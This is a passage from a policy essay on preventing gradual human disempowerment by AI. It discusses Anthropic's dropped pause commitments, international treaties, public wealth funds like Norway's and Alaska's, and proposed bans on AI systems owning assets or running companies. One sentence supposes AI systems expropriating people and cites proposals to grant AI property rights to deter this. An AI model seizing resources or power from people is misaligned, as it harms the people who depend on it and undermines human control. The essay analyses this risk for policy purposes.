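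Anthropic's reasoning is plausible up to a point. If a developer six months ahead of its rivals pauses for a year, it will come back six months behind, and the public will be exposed to a similar model anyway. But every developer can say this about the others, so the argument would excuse all of them from pausing. It is also strongest when competition is fiercest, which is when a promise to pause is most needed.

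Competition did not make Anthropic drop all of its limits. In February, the same month it dropped its pause commitments, it refused the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of Claude, even though it lost a major customer as a result. By pausing, it could have lost its position in the industry. The pause commitments were also only promises, which no court could enforce and which did not bind Anthropic's rivals. A law that applied to every developer would remove the company's stated reason for continuing development, at least within the countries that adopted the law.

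### Remedies and what they need

Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They still think restrictions could buy time, but countries would need to coordinate them, because otherwise the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power.

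A treaty could stop competition from wearing down legal limits if it covered nearly all the countries able to build advanced AI and if inspectors could detect violations before the violator gained a decisive lead. Large data centres are easier to find than biological weapons laboratories because they use as much electricity as a city. But inspectors would also have to know what the computers were doing. States outside the treaty would need a reason to join, such as access to chips or markets.

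Drago and Laine object to any treaty that would create a global authority with the power to stop AI development. They fear that such an authority would become a danger, since nobody could correct it if it became corrupt. They would rather spread AI widely, build defences against its misuse and develop tools that make human workers more productive. This would preserve people's bargaining power as long as a person working with AI achieved more than AI alone, though they accept that this would not last forever.

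Public ownership would give people an income that did not depend on their work. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Spending 3% of it a year, roughly what the government's own guideline allows, would provide about $9,000 each, which is not enough to live on in Norway. A fund meant to replace wages would have to be much larger. Voters would also have to keep control of it, or its managers would gain the leverage over citizens that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

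Limits are easier to pass before anybody profits from breaking them. Drago and Laine want legislators to ban AI systems from owning assets, holding shares and serving as directors or senior executives now, while the idea still sounds silly. *Position* similarly argues for introducing a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The ban on owning assets would rule out the AI property rights that Salib and Goldstein, and Assadi, hope would keep the peace with machines or deter them from expropriating people. It would also have few natural defenders, because hardly anyone would notice a yearly benefit from it.

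In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund and to prevent legislators from spending the capital. An ordinary law later gave every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The dividend had plenty of defenders, but when oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that the constitution did not protect the dividend. The constitutional rule against spending the capital is still in force.
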